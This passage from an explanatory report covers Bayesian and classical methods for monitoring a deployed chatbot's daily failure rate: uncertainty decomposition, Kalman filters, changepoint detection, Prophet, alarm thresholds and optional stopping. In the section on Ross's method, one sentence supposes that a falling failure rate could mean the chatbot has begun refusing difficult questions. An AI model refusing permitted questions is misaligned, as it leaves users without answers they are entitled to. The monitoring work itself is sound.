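Hüllermeier also co-wrote, with Sale, Kotelevskii and Panov, a 2026 position paper called *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*. As Alamri and colleagues summarise it, the paper accepts that the split is relative to a stated setup. What counts as reducible depends on whether the setup allows more data, additional features or a richer class of models, so the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another. On this view, the alleged failures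 of the dichotomy are "better understood as flaws of particular mathematical frameworks".

This is close to what Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen wrote in 2009, and not far from what the critics want. Kirchhof and colleagues ask people who use the words to say straight away what they mean and what problem they are trying to solve, but don't propose abandoning the words. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what happens when people leave the setup unstated. Young says they usually assume more data of the same kind, an assumption his example breaks. Defenders can reply that careless use of the words doesn't count against a careful definition.

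The defenders seem right that the distinction is meaningful once someone has stated the setup. It is harder to accept that the distinction is indispensable, since the decision about the engineer could be made without using either word.

### What a monitoring team can use

Within a stated model, the split between parameter uncertainty and noise is exact. With one constant failure rate, as in the previous section, the figures are 0.96 for parameter uncertainty and 9.58 for noise.

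The split does not cover error in the model. The two terms add up to about 10.5, but the daily counts for the chatbot with two products have a variance of about 25.4. Neither term includes the missing 15, because the model assumes a single rate. A longer reference period would shrink the 0.96 and leave the team more confident in a total that is less than half the true variance. To notice the problem, the team has to compare the model with the observed counts.

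Separating parameter uncertainty from noise is useful when they call for different actions. A team needs the separation to decide how to spend next month's budget, but not to decide whether today's count is unusual, because the alarm limits depend only on the combined distribution. After ten days of reference data, most of the variance is noise, so fixing the chatbot would improve the daily forecast far more than extra checks of the same kind. If the failure rate fell from 5% to 2.5%, the noise variance would fall from 9.5 to about 4.9. Noise is irreducible only in the sense that checking more answers won't reduce it, and a team that takes the word literally may put up with failures it could prevent.

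| Why the daily count is hard to predict | What would help |
|---|---|
| The team has a poor estimate of the failure rate | Check more answers to the same mix of questions |
| The mix of products changes and nobody records it | Record the product |
| The log includes the product but the model ignores it | Fit a separate rate for each product |
| Customers ask about a topic missing from the reference period | Check answers on that topic |
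| Answers about a single product fail unpredictably | Improve the chatbot |

Some researchers would call the third problem aleatoric and others epistemic, but they would presumably agree on the remedy. When a team writes "noise, assuming one constant rate" in its monitoring notes instead of just "noise", the next person knows which assumption to question if the counts start to vary more than the model predicts.

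## Choosing a model for a rate that changes

A team monitors a chatbot because its failure rate may change, but most of the intervals so far assume a constant rate. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several things besides users' prompts that can shift in a deployed language-model system, including the model, the document retrieval system, the tools, user feedback and the refusal policy. Some shifts are gradual, as when customers turn to a new product, and others happen overnight, as when an engineer installs a new model. A statistical model of the failure rate therefore needs an assumption about how the rate can change. That assumption determines how fast the band follows a change and how wide it is when the rate is constant.

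The models below are easiest to compare on the same data. Suppose the chatbot fails on 5% of answers for 90 days and then on 9% for ten days, and the team checks 200 answers a day. That gives 900 failures in the first 18,000 checked answers and 180 in the last 2,000.

### One constant rate

The simplest model treats every answer ever checked as evidence about a single rate. The team updates the Beta distribution as it did for the reference period. After 100 days, a flat prior gives Beta(1081, 18921), whose middle 95% runs from about 5.1% to 5.7%.

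That interval excludes the present rate of 9% by a wide margin, and also the earlier rate of 5%. It is a good estimate of the average over the 100 days, which is 5.4%, but operators need the present rate. The band's width doesn't show that the rate has changed. The band is slightly narrower on day 100 than on day 90, because under this model its width depends almost entirely on the number of answers. If the chatbot kept failing 9% of the time, the pooled estimate would take another 80 days to reach even 7%.

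Many teams would instead pool only the last ten days, which gives an interval of about 7.8% to 10.3%. This works here because the window happens to start when the rate changed. A 30-day window would have mixed the two rates again, and a three-day window would have produced a very wide band. Choosing the window's length means guessing how long the rate stays constant, and it is better to put that guess into the model.

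### A rate that drifts

The local-level model assumes that the rate takes a small random step every day, so that it follows a random walk:

today's rate = yesterday's rate + step, where the step has variance τ²

today's observed share = today's rate + noise, where the noise has variance R

Both the step and the noise follow normal distributions with mean zero. For the chatbot, the noise is the chance variation in a sample of 200. At a 5% failure rate, its variance R is 5 × 95 / 200 = 2.375 squared percentage points, so its standard deviation is about 1.5 points. If the team set the standard deviation of the daily step at 0.25 points, τ² would be 0.0625 and the rate would typically change by about one point over 16 days.

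The Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for models of this kind, updates the estimate once a day. Mandap (2026), in *Statistical Foundations for a Google Play User-Review Sentiment Index*, derives the steps for an index that tracks the mood of app reviews. Let P be the variance of the team's estimate after yesterday's data. Overnight the estimate stays the same, but its variance grows, because the rate may have moved:

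P(before today's data) = P + τ²

When today's share of failures arrives, the filter moves the estimate part of the way towards it. The fraction K is the Kalman gain:

K = P(before) / (P(before) + R)

new estimate = old estimate + K × (today's share − old estimate)

new P = K × R

After the ten-day reference period, the variance was about 0.24. The overnight step raises it to 0.30, and the next day's 200 answers, with a gain of 0.11, reduce it to 0.27. The team is less certain than before, even though it has checked more answers, because the earlier figure assumed a constant rate and the new model allows the rate to change.

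The variance goes on rising until the amount that each day's data removes equals the amount that each night adds. It then stays put. Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025), in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, give the gain at that point:

K = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2, where q = τ²/R

For the chatbot, K is about 0.15 and the variance settles at 0.355, so the 95% interval extends about 1.2 points on either side of the estimate. The filter is then an exponentially weighted average in which each day counts 85% as much as the next. Donker van Heel and Shephard show that the total weight in such an average approaches a limit as the record gets longer. Here the limit is about 6.7 days, or roughly 1,340 answers. The other 18,700 or so answers in the 100-day record don't narrow the band.

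Checking more answers each day still narrows the band, though less than under a constant rate. With 800 answers a day instead of 200, the band would shrink by about a third, whereas a constant-rate band would shrink by half. The filter also adjusts to uneven checking. Mandap lets R vary from day to day because some periods bring fewer reviews. If the chatbot's checkers read only 50 answers one Sunday, the gain for that day would fall from 0.15 to 0.04.

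On the 100-day record, the filter's interval on the last day runs from about 7.0% to 9.4%, which includes the true rate of 9%. This calculation keeps R at its value for a 5% rate. The noise is larger at 9%, and accounting for that would make the filter respond a little more slowly. If every day after the change brought exactly 18 failures, the interval would exclude 9% for the first seven days. The estimate would move during that week, but the interval's width would stay the same because the formula for P doesn't use the observed shares.

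*Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (2026) treats this as a general weakness. Filters of this type can give over-confident results when the assumed model is wrong, because they don't detect the mismatch. A jump of four points is sixteen times the typical daily step the team assumed. Applied to the chatbot, Mandap's result on shrinkage (pulling an estimate towards a prior value) implies that on the day of a jump larger than about two points, the raw share from 200 answers is on average closer to the truth than the filter's estimate.

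A smaller step narrows the interval but makes the estimate slower to follow a real change. If the team had set the step at 0.05 points instead of 0.25, the interval would extend about 0.5 points either side, but after ten days at 9% the estimate would have reached only 6.1%. Software can estimate the step from past data, although a few weeks of records are rarely enough to separate drift from noise, a problem that a later section discusses. The random walk also has no pull back towards a normal level. The next section covers models that add one, for processes that recover.

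### Abrupt changes

Many failures of deployed systems are sudden. *Bayes Watch* (Murph, Storlie and colleagues, 2023) describes a model at the Mayo Clinic that identifies patients who may need palliative care. Once, the units of a laboratory test changed in the medical records without the modelling team's knowledge, and another time a fault in the data pipeline sharply increased the number of missing values. A random walk with small steps describes neither event well.

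*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) instead assumes that the record consists of runs, each with a constant rate. When a run ends, the rate jumps to a new value that is independent of the old one. Because the start of the current run is unknown, the method keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates all of them each day. The team chooses the hazard H, which is the probability that a run ends on any given day, and the prior for a new run, which describes the rates that are plausible after a change.

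Suppose the team sets H at 1%, which means a change about every 100 days, and considers every rate from 0% to 20% equally plausible after a change. Each day the method calculates how probable the day's count was under each run length, using only the data in that run. It then applies two rules:

growth: P(run is one day longer) ∝ P(run) × P(count | run) × (1 − H)

reset: P(new run starts tomorrow) ∝ the sum over all runs of P(run) × P(count | run) × H

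The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing every result by their total makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the chatbot has 18 failures on day 91, the first day after its change. The team is sure that the first 90 days were a single run, so before seeing the count it assigns a 99% probability to that run and 1% to a new one starting that morning. Under the long run, which has 900 failures in 18,000, the probability of 18 failures is 0.0065. Under a new run it is 0.0249, because a new run could have almost any rate. The growth step for the long run is 0.99 × 0.0065 × 0.99, or about 0.0064, and for the new run it is 0.01 × 0.0249 × 0.99, or about 0.00025. The reset step takes the remaining 1% from both runs, about 0.00007 in total. After dividing by the sum of all three, the long run still has a probability of 95.3%, so one bad day is weak evidence of a change.

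| Day | Failures in 200 | Original run continues | New run began on day 91 | New run began later or starts tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 18 | 95.3% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| 92 | 17 | 80.5% | 16.8% | 2.6% |
| 93 | 19 | 17.8% | 73.6% | 8.6% |
| 94 | 18 | 2.0% | 88.3% | 9.7% |

The probability of a new run grows after day 91 because the new run's rate estimate, updated on the first bad day, predicts the following bad days well. The original run's estimate is based on 18,000 older answers, so new data hardly change it.

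The band narrows during a run, as it does under a constant rate, and widens abruptly after a change because the new run has few data. Adams and MacKay saw this in measurements from a well, where the prediction's uncertainty jumped whenever the drill entered a new layer of rock. For the chatbot, the run that began on day 91 has an interval of about 7.2% to 11.2% on day 94 and about 7.8% to 10.3% on day 100. A single interval can mislead just after a change, while it is unclear whether the old run has ended. On day 92 the interval is 4.8% to 5.4% under the original run and about 6.4% to 11.9% under the new one, and the average over both runs is 5.8%, which lies outside both intervals. A chart should therefore show the probability of a recent change next to the band.

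The useful figure for an alarm is the probability that the current run is short, say less than a week old. Operators can easily monitor the probability that a new run starts tomorrow instead. With a constant hazard, that probability is always exactly H, whatever the data, because the reset step moves the same share of each run's probability to a new run. An alarm on it would never fire.

The two settings have a large effect. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) notes that a higher hazard makes detection more sensitive. With a hazard of 0.1% instead of 1%, the probability of a change by day 93 would be about 31% instead of 82%. With the 1% hazard but a prior that also allowed rates up to 100%, it would be about 48%, because a new run that could have any rate gives each particular count a low probability. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026)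 suggests raising the probability of a change around launches, price changes and new policies. If the team had released a software update on the morning of day 91 and used a hazard of 10% for that day, the 18 failures alone would have raised the probability of a change to about 30%.

*Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 174 real series of software speed measurements in which eleven Mozilla engineers had marked the changes. It was clearly the best of nine online methods, which process data as they arrive. With default settings, it found 80% of the marked changes, and 58% of its detections were right. After tuning, it found 68% of the changes, and 73% of its detections were right. Most of the other methods did little better than a dummy detector that flagged a change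 at every 300th point.

The tuned Bayesian method still did worse overall than the *t*-test Mozilla already used, which compares measurements before and after each point. The *t*-test found only 58% of the changes, but 99% of its detections were right. Its F1 score, which combines those two percentages, was 0.71, compared with 0.67 for the tuned Bayesian method. The comparison somewhat favours the *t*-test because it uses 12 measurements from after the suspected change, so it has to wait for them. However, Besbes and colleagues chose the Bayesian method's settings on the same series they scored, which favours that method. A team that can wait for the later measurements may not need the more complex Bayesian method.

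A single outlying day can also look like a run of its own. Some versions of the method resist outliers, and a later section describes one.

### Trend and season

Neither the random walk nor the changepoint model accounts for calendar patterns. Suppose the chatbot fails on 4% of answers on weekdays and 7.5% at weekends, when customers ask harder questions, for a weekly average of 5%. A local-level band would rise every weekend and fall every Monday, each time slightly after the failure rate had changed.

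Prophet, a forecasting tool from Facebook, models a changing rate as the sum of a trend, seasonal patterns such as a weekly cycle, holiday effects and noise. Taylor and Letham designed it for analysts who have many series to forecast and want settings they can understand and adjust (*Forecasting at Scale*, 2017). Prophet fits all the parts to the whole history at once and has no daily update rule, so the team refits it to include new data.

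Monitoring products use Prophet's intervals as alarm limits. Seldon's *Prophet Detector* flags any value outside the forecast interval, and its documentation lists the need to refit as one of the main drawbacks. The *Anomaly + Forecast* feature in Amplitude, an analytics product, also uses Prophet. Its "agile" mode has a 95% interval and trains on the 120 days before the dates on the chart, so a fault during the charted dates doesn't affect the limits.

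Prophet's documentation page *Uncertainty Intervals* lists the trend, the seasonal pattern and the noise as the three sources of uncertainty. By default, the interval includes only uncertainty from the trend and the noise. Including uncertainty from the seasonal pattern requires full Bayesian sampling, which takes minutes instead of seconds.

For the chatbot, the uncertainty in the estimated level is small if the record is long. Suppose each day of the week has its own level, estimated only from past data for that day. After four weeks, the Saturday level is estimated from four Saturdays, so the variance of the estimate is a quarter of the variance of a single Saturday's share. Leaving out the estimate's variance makes the interval about 11% too narrow, and a nominal 80% interval would contain about 75% of Saturdays. After a year, the difference would be negligible.

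The trend is the larger problem. Prophet finds where the trend changed in the past and assumes that future changes will be as frequent and as large on average. According to the documentation for Vangja, another forecasting package, Prophet simulates such changes at random times, then adds normally distributed noise whose size it estimates from the errors of the fit. The band therefore widens the further ahead the forecast goes. It is also wider if the user allows a more flexible trend, because the fit then finds more changes in the past. After 90 steady days at 5%, the fit would find few changes, so the band would allow for few.

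Prophet's documentation says this assumption "is probably not true" and tells users not to expect accurate coverage. *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting* (2024), the only comparison here, tested several kinds of interval on forecasts of five stock prices. All of them contained the true price less often than they should have, and Prophet's own intervals did worst. Stock prices are difficult to forecast and have little stable trend or seasonal pattern, so a chatbot's weekly pattern might suit Prophet better.

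Prophet's default 80% interval is also a poor alarm limit, because even with perfect coverage one ordinary day in five falls outside it. For the chatbot, that would mean about three false alarms a month from high values alone.

### A test of early warning

Structural time-series models combine the ideas above and can include a drifting level, a seasonal pattern, and a regression on other series that move with the one of interest. CausalImpact, a widely used Bayesian software package, fits such a model to the period before a change, forecasts what would have happened without the change, and treats the gap between the forecast and the data as the effect. Analysts usually run it after the change. In July 2026, Pellegrini asked in *Sensitivity and Early Detection of Bayesian Causal Impact Models for Marketing Interventions* whether it could also give early warning.

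Pellegrini used six months of daily counts of the automated messages that the travel company Despegar sent to customers who had abandoned a purchase, about 300 a day. He fitted the model to the first five months and forecast the sixth, using the number of abandoned purchases and the volume of product searches as helper series. To simulate a fault, he cut the sixth month's counts by 10%, 20%, 30% or 50%, or left them unchanged. He repeated this 100 times after rescaling the series and adding 5% random noise, and tried interval widths from 60% to 90% and waiting times from 5 to 15 days.

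The first alarm rule fired when more than 40% of days fell below the forecast interval. With an 80% interval and no fault, it fired in 5% of runs after five days, 78% after seven and none after ten. The rule is easiest to trigger at seven days, because "more than 40%" means three days out of five, three out of seven or five out of ten. But this explains little of the 78%. If the interval had been accurate and the days independent, three or more of seven days would have fallen below it only about 2.6% of the time. Message counts were probably low that week, and most runs repeated the dip because all 100 were noisy copies of the same month.

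A second rule required three consecutive days of negative impact. With an 80% interval it gave no false alarms in any run, and its detection rates were the same after 7, 10 and 15 days:

| Cut in message volume | Runs with an alarm within 10 days (80% interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 95% |
| 50% | 100% |

Pellegrini recommends an 80% interval and ten days as a reasonable compromise. The width matters a lot, since the same rule with a 60% interval fired in 95% of fault-free runs. However, the written rule compares each day only with the central forecast and does not mention the interval, so a team copying it would have to guess how to use the width.

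The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 100 runs share one real month and one real first week. Pellegrini names repeated tests over shifting windows as the next step. A 20% loss, which a business would care about, went unnoticed half the time. It seems likely that elsewhere, too, a model with good helper series can miss a moderate fault for a week or more.

### What speaks for each model

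The constant-rate model is best for a short stretch in which the team has good reason to think nothing changed, such as a reference period on a single software version. If the rate is constant, no other model uses the data as well. After 90 steady days, its interval extends 0.3 percentage points either side of 5%, compared with 1.2 for the local-level model, which is wider because it allows for the rate to change every day.

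The local-level model suits slow change with no obvious date, such as a gradual shift in what customers ask. It is easy to compute and handles uneven checking. Changepoint detection suits systems that change through releases and faults, and it is the only one of the four that gives a probability that something happened recently. A team that logs its releases can often skip the inference and start a new run on each release date. Prophet or a structural model is worth the extra complexity when there are many weeks of data to fit and either a strong weekly cycle or a good helper series. The product mix from the previous section would be a natural helper series for the chatbot.

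A team that can't decide on one model can use two. Katz suggests fitting a light "shadow" model to recent data alongside the main one and treating disagreement between them as evidence of drift. On day 100, the chatbot's pooled interval ends at 5.7% and the interval from the last ten days starts at 7.8%. Each chart looks stable on its own, but the intervals don't overlap, so they can't both contain the current rate.

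## Setting an alarm threshold

To turn a band into an alarm, the team has to choose a limit. A "5%" or "95%" attached to that limit could be its false-alarm rate, its alarm precision or the posterior probability of a fault (the probability, given the data so far, that something has changed). A limit that sets one of these to a chosen value usually does not set the other two to that value.

### How many alarms are real

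Suppose the chatbot undergoes one real change every 200 days on average. The alarm catches 80% of changes on the day they happen and fires on 5% of quiet days. Bayes' rule gives the precision:

precision = P(change) × P(alarm | change) / [P(change) × P(alarm | change) + P(quiet) × P(alarm | quiet)]

= 0.005 × 0.80 / (0.005 × 0.80 + 0.995 × 0.05) ≈ 0.074

In 200 days the operators would get about ten false alarms and, on average, 0.8 real ones, so about 7% of alarms would be real. The operators would probably soon stop checking them.

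Catching every change would raise precision only to 9%, because nearly all the alarms come from the 199 quiet days. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% instead would raise it to 29%. Firing only after two bad days in a row would raise it to about 56%, but the alarm would come a day later and catch only 64% of changes in their first two days. The 56% figure also assumes that bad days are independent, which may not hold if the model omits variation such as promotions.

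The calculation counts only the day of the change as faulty. If faults usually lasted five days, 5 days in 200 would be faulty and about 29% of alarm days would be real, though several of them would come from the same fault. The 80% detection rate is also a guess until the team measures it, for example with seeded faults, which a later section covers.

### Why a posterior threshold is not a false-alarm rate

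In an earlier example, calling out an engineer needlessly cost £300 and missing a fault cost £2,000, so the team should call once the probability of a fault passes 13%. Ross (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes*, gives the same rule in general form. The alarm should fire when the probability that the process is normal falls below

cost of a missed fault / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed fault)

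which here is 2,000 / 2,300, or 87%.

Suppose that a fault doubles the failure rate from 5% to 10%, that one day in 200 brings a fault, and that the alarm fires when the posterior probability of a fault reaches 13%. Observing 19 failures in 200 raises that probability from 0.5% to 12.9%, and 20 failures raise it to 24%, so the alarm fires at 20 or more. If the normal rate is exactly 5%, that happens on 0.27% of days without a fault. The alarm catches 53% of faults on their first day, and half of all alarms are real.

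If the team believed that faults occurred on one day in 20, the same 13% threshold would put the limit at 16 failures, and the false-alarm rate would be 4.4%. The chatbot behaves the same on quiet days in both cases, so the difference comes only from the team's belief about faults.

The posterior probability is conditional on the observed data, while the false-alarm rate is conditional on the chatbot being normal. Credibility and coverage differ in the same way. Ross adds that a posterior has no false-alarm rate until someone chooses a rule for acting on it, and that the cost formula is exact only for a single decision. A team that decides again every day should also consider the consequences of delay and what tomorrow's data might show.

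### Thirty looks at a 95% limit

Even a limit with a correct 5% false-alarm rate gives many false alarms if the team checks it daily. The probability of at least one false alarm in 30 independent quiet days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The chatbot's alarm at 17 or more failures has a daily false-alarm rate of 2.4%, so it would fire falsely at least once in about half of all quiet months.

A pointwise 95% band has a 95% probability of containing the value on any given day, while a simultaneous 95% band has a 95% probability of containing the values on every day in a stated window, so it has to be wider. For 30 independent days, the daily false-alarm rate has to fall from 5% to about 0.17%. For the chatbot, that means setting the alarm at 21 or more failures, which would cause a false alarm in about 3% of months with no real change if the normal rate is exactly 5%. This alarm would catch a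 doubled failure rate on the first day 44% of the time, compared with 79% for the alarm at 17.

The guarantee holds only within the window. Over a year with no real problems, the alarm at 21 would have about a 35% chance of firing at least once. Confidence sequences, which a later section describes, give a guarantee with no time limit.

Parameter uncertainty again matters more over many days than on a single day, because any error in the estimated rate affects every day. If the chatbot's normal rate were 6%, the top of the credible interval from the reference period, the alarm at 21 would fire falsely in about 25% of quiet months. Averaged over the whole posterior, the chance of a false alarm in a quiet month is about 6%, roughly twice what it would be if the rate were known to be 5%.

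The risk of a false alarm grows more slowly when each look reuses earlier data, as it does when a team updates a credible interval daily. Zhou and Ji (2021), in *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, calculated this risk for a trial of up to 1,000 patients that stops as soon as the posterior probability of a benefit passes 95%. If the drug has no effect, the chance of wrongly declaring a benefit is 5% with one look at the end, 8% with two looks, 17% with ten, 30% with 100 and 39% with 1,000. Ten independent looks would have given 40% rather than 17%. To keep the error at 5% with five looks, the trial needs a posterior threshold of 98.3% instead of 95%.

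### Calibrating the threshold by simulation

A team can simulate periods with no real change and choose the threshold that gives an acceptable number of false alarms, instead of working out a limit day by day. Ross does this for processes that nobody can simply switch off. A hospital stays open while managers investigate poor results, and a company may keep its chatbot running while engineers look for a fault. The team then needs to know whether the process is in control now, meaning that it behaves as it did in the reference period.

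The method resembles the changepoint detection of the previous section but has two kinds of run. In a normal run, the data follow a reference distribution that the team learned beforehand and never updates, so a slow decline can't change what counts as normal. In a faulty run, the rate is a new draw from a prior for faults. After each observation the method updates the probability that the current run is normal, and the alarm fires while that probability is below a threshold. When engineers repair the fault, the method can detect the return to normal, whereas ordinary changepoint detection would treat the repair as a jump to another unknown rate.

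In one simulated run, a factory's defect rate rose from 1% to 1.5% after batch 50, returned to 1% after batch 100 and rose to 2% after batch 150. With 500 items per batch and a threshold of 0.5, the alarm came on at batch 61, cleared at batch 115 and came on again at batch 153.

The main experiments use the time between failures, with a normal rate of 10 failures per unit of time. To calibrate the threshold, Ross simulated 50 reference observations and calculated the posterior for the normal rate. Ross then drew one rate from that posterior, simulated 200 fault-free observations at that rate and recorded the probability of being in control after each one. After 1,000 repetitions, the threshold that came closest to one false alarm per 200 observations was 0.485. Drawing a single rate for the whole sequence matters because it reproduces the shared error that doubled the chatbot's monthly risk.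 A team with real reference data would calculate the posterior from that data instead of simulating a reference sample.

A threshold of 0.485 looks like a rule to act when a fault is more likely than not, but that is a coincidence. When Ross changed the prior for faults and recalibrated to the same target, the threshold moved from 0.225 to 0.650:

| Average fault rate under the prior | Calibrated threshold | Average delay in detecting a true fault rate of 40 |
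|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.225 | 9.7 observations |
| 40 | 0.485 | 6.6 observations |
| 60 | 0.605 | 6.4 observations |
| 100 | 0.650 | 7.8 observations |

This is probably because a fault rate of 20 is close to the normal rate of 10, so ordinary runs of short gaps often look like faults, and the threshold has to be low to avoid false alarms. A team that copied 0.485 to a chart with a different fault prior would miss its target without knowing it.

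The same target can lead to a threshold near one. In another experiment, a factory's defect rate drifted slowly upwards, and any rate up to 2% was acceptable. The calibrated threshold was about 0.985, so the alarm fired as soon as the probability of an unacceptable rate passed 1.5%. The alarm detected the crossing almost immediately but also fired an average of 1.6 times per run before the rate reached 2%. A threshold of 0.5 reduced early alarms to 0.26 per run, with a delay of 2.9 batches. A threshold of 0.1 gave almost no early alarms but increased the delay to 9.0 batches.

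### How it compares with a classical chart

Ross also compared the calibrated method with a classical chart, which looks for a change in the average time between failures and has a nominal target of one false alarm per 200 observations. Each figure is an average over 1,000 simulated sequences:

| Measure | Bayesian method | Classical chart |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, single lasting fault | 6.49 | 8.20 |
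| Delay, first of two faults | 6.57 | 7.70 |
| Delay in noticing recovery | 4.56 | 5.55 |
| Delay, second fault | 5.66 | 6.33 |
| False alarms per run, single fault | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| False alarms per run, two faults | 0.54 | 0.37 |

The Bayesian method detected faults one or two observations sooner and missed none, while the classical chart missed a little over 1%. But the Bayesian prior was centred on a fault rate of 40, the rate of the first fault, and the classical chart had no such information. With the prior centred on 20, the Bayesian method took 9.7 observations to detect the first fault, compared with 7.7 for the classical chart. The Bayesian method also gave more false alarms in the runs with two faults. The experiment shows that good information about likely faults speeds up detection, but it is weaker evidence about which method is better without that information.

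Scarce reference data hurt the method far more. With a very vague prior for the normal rate and 50 reference observations, the method worked almost as well as in the main experiment. With the same prior and only five observations, calibration failed. Even the lowest available threshold, 0.005, didn't meet the false-alarm target. At that threshold, the method missed 18.9% of first faults and 11.3% of second ones, and took about 17 observations to detect the first faults it did catch. Five days of checking would give the chatbot team 1,000 answers, which is a much better position than five observations suggest, but a team that monitors something rare, such as serious safety incidents, might not have enough data.

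The method did worst when failures became less frequent. The prior was built for increases, but Ross halved the failure rate, and the method missed the first such fault in 76.9% of runs and the second in 44.4%. For the chatbot, a falling failure rate could be a sign of a problem, such as checkers becoming careless or the chatbot beginning to refuse difficult questions. A team that wants to detect such changes needs a prior that includes them, and Ross suggests a mixture of increases and decreases.

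Smaller departures had less effect. When 10% of the reference observations came from a faulty process, the average delay rose only from 6.6 to 7.2 observations. When the rate climbed from 10 to 40 over 50 observations, the alarm came about 23 observations after the climb began, soon after the rate had doubled.

### Stopping when the posterior looks convincing

Suppose the chatbot team tests an update by checking answers from both versions and stops as soon as the posterior odds of a real difference reach 9 to 1. Statisticians call this optional stopping, and they disagree about whether it spoils a Bayesian conclusion.

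*Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (Deng, Lu and Chen, 2016) proves that posterior odds keep their meaning under optional stopping. If many experiments stop at odds of 9 to 1, about nine will have a real effect for every one that does not. The odds compare how probable the data so far are with and without an effect. A stopping rule that uses only those data stops at the same point for the same data, whether or not there is an effect, so it does not change the ratio.

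Deng and colleagues checked this with 100,000 simulated experiments, half with a real effect and half without, each with up to 100 observations. Stopping at odds of 9 to 1 raised the false-alarm rate, the share of no-effect experiments that declared an effect, from 1.8% to 6.0%. Among all declared effects, the share that were false rose from 3.7% to 9%, still below the 10% that odds of 9 to 1 imply, so the posterior odds were still correct. Experiments ended after about 55 observations on average and detected 60% of real effects instead of 47%.

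The proof requires the analyst to know the prior odds, use all the data and decide when to stop without looking ahead. Deng and colleagues warn that it doesn't cover a team that finishes a test, finds nothing, and then searches the record for an earlier moment when the odds looked good. It also doesn't cover a team that keeps revising and retesting a feature until a test succeeds, unless the team combines the evidence from all the tests.

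De Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, accept the theorem but doubt that its assumptions describe ordinary practice. Simulations like those above draw the true effects from the analyst's prior, but many analysts use a default prior, chosen for convenience or its mathematical properties, and don't believe that real effects follow it. One common default, applied to a crop's height in metres, implies a more than one in twenty chance that a new fertiliser adds at least six metres.

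To test what happens when the prior is chosen only for convenience, de Heide and Grünwald fixed the true effect at 30 centimetres instead of drawing it from the prior. With a fixed sample size, the posterior odds were slightly off. When sampling stopped at odds of 10 to 1 or after 25 observations, the posterior odds were on average well above the true odds. Other plausible effects gave similar results.

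They also propose asking whether the analyst would bet at the odds the prior implies. The flat prior on the chatbot's failure rate fails this check, since nobody on the team would bet at even odds that a new chatbot gets most answers wrong. The prior did little harm in the reference period, when 2,000 answers outweighed it, but it could do more in a test that may stop after a few dozen answers.

Zhou and Ji simulated trials in which most drugs had small effects, stopping each trial once the probability of a benefit passed 95%. When the prior matched the real spread of effects, about 5% of declared benefits were false, even with 1,000 looks. When the prior was 100 times too wide, 0.9% were false with one look and 22.5% with 1,000. A prior that does no visible harm in a single analysis can therefore do a lot of harm when a team monitors continuously.

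Deng and colleagues are right if the prior matches how often real effects occur, and how large they are, where the team uses the rule. De Heide and Grünwald are right if the team chose the prior for convenience or wants the odds to hold for a particular size of effect. In both cases, the false-alarm rate still rises with repeated looks.

The chatbot's alarm at 20 failures depends on the same condition. If faults occur on one day in 200, as the team assumed, half of its alarms are real. If the true figure is one in 1,000, only about 17% are real, although the operator sees the same posterior. Deng and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past experiments, and a team with a good incident log could do the same if future faults resemble past ones.

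### Waiting for a precise answer

A team can also limit the damage from early stopping by collecting data until its estimate is precise enough. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (Kazin, August 2026) proposes that the team first set a range of values whose difference from normal does not matter in practice. The team then stops when the credible interval is narrower than a chosen width and lies entirely inside or entirely outside that range.

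Kazin compared this dual rule with each condition alone in 5,000 simulated series of up to 1,500 tosses of a fair coin. Any probability of heads from 45% to 55% counted as fair, and the target width was 8 percentage points.

| Stop when the interval is | Series with a verdict | Series that wrongly rejected the fair coin | Median tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely inside or outside the range | 98.2% | 6.3% | 521 |
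| Narrow enough | 37.9% | 0% | 599 |
| Both | 97.8% | 0% | 627 |

The first rule can stop on an unusual early run of heads. The second rule avoids that but often stops with an interval that crosses the edge of the range. The dual rule continues past that point, which adds a median of about 5% more tosses.

The zero is for a coin in the middle of the range. When the true probability was 55%, at the edge of the range, the dual rule gave a decision in only 19% of series. It also wrongly rejected about 10% of coins close to the edge. Kazin tested the rule only on yes/no data with a flat prior. Much of the benefit comes from the width condition, which in effect sets a minimum sample of about 600 tosses.

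For the chatbot, Kazin's planning formula gives the number of answers needed for an interval of a chosen width:

answers needed ≈ 4 × 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) / width² − 1

At a 5% failure rate, narrowing the credible band to a width of 2 percentage points takes about 1,820 answers, or nine days of checking. This is far too slow for an alarm about a sudden fault, but it suits slower decisions, such as whether a repair has brought the failure rate back to normal. In that case the team can wait, and deciding too early that the repair worked would leave customers with a broken chatbot.

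## When the model is wrong

The thresholds in the previous section depended on a model of how ordinary days vary. If that model is wrong, a team can apply them correctly and still get far more false alarms than it planned for. A model is misspecified when none of its parameter settings describes how the data arise. The one-rate model of the chatbot is misspecified if promotions change the failure rate from day to day, because no single rate produces such data.

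Most models are misspecified to some degree. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) writes that a wrong model is usually more troublesome than a poor prior, and that more data generally do not reduce the wrong model's effect.

A wrong model can centre a band on the wrong value. For example, a team that pools data from before and after a change might estimate a rate of 5.4% when the current rate is 9%. A wrong model can also centre the band correctly but give it the wrong width. Widening the band can fix its width but won't correct its centre.

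### Where the posterior settles

In the reference period, the data were about 6.5 times as probable at a rate of 5% as at 6%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence turns comparisons of this kind into an average per observation. For a true distribution p₀ and a model's distribution p_θ, it is

KL(p₀, p_θ) = E[log(p₀(x) / p_θ(x))]

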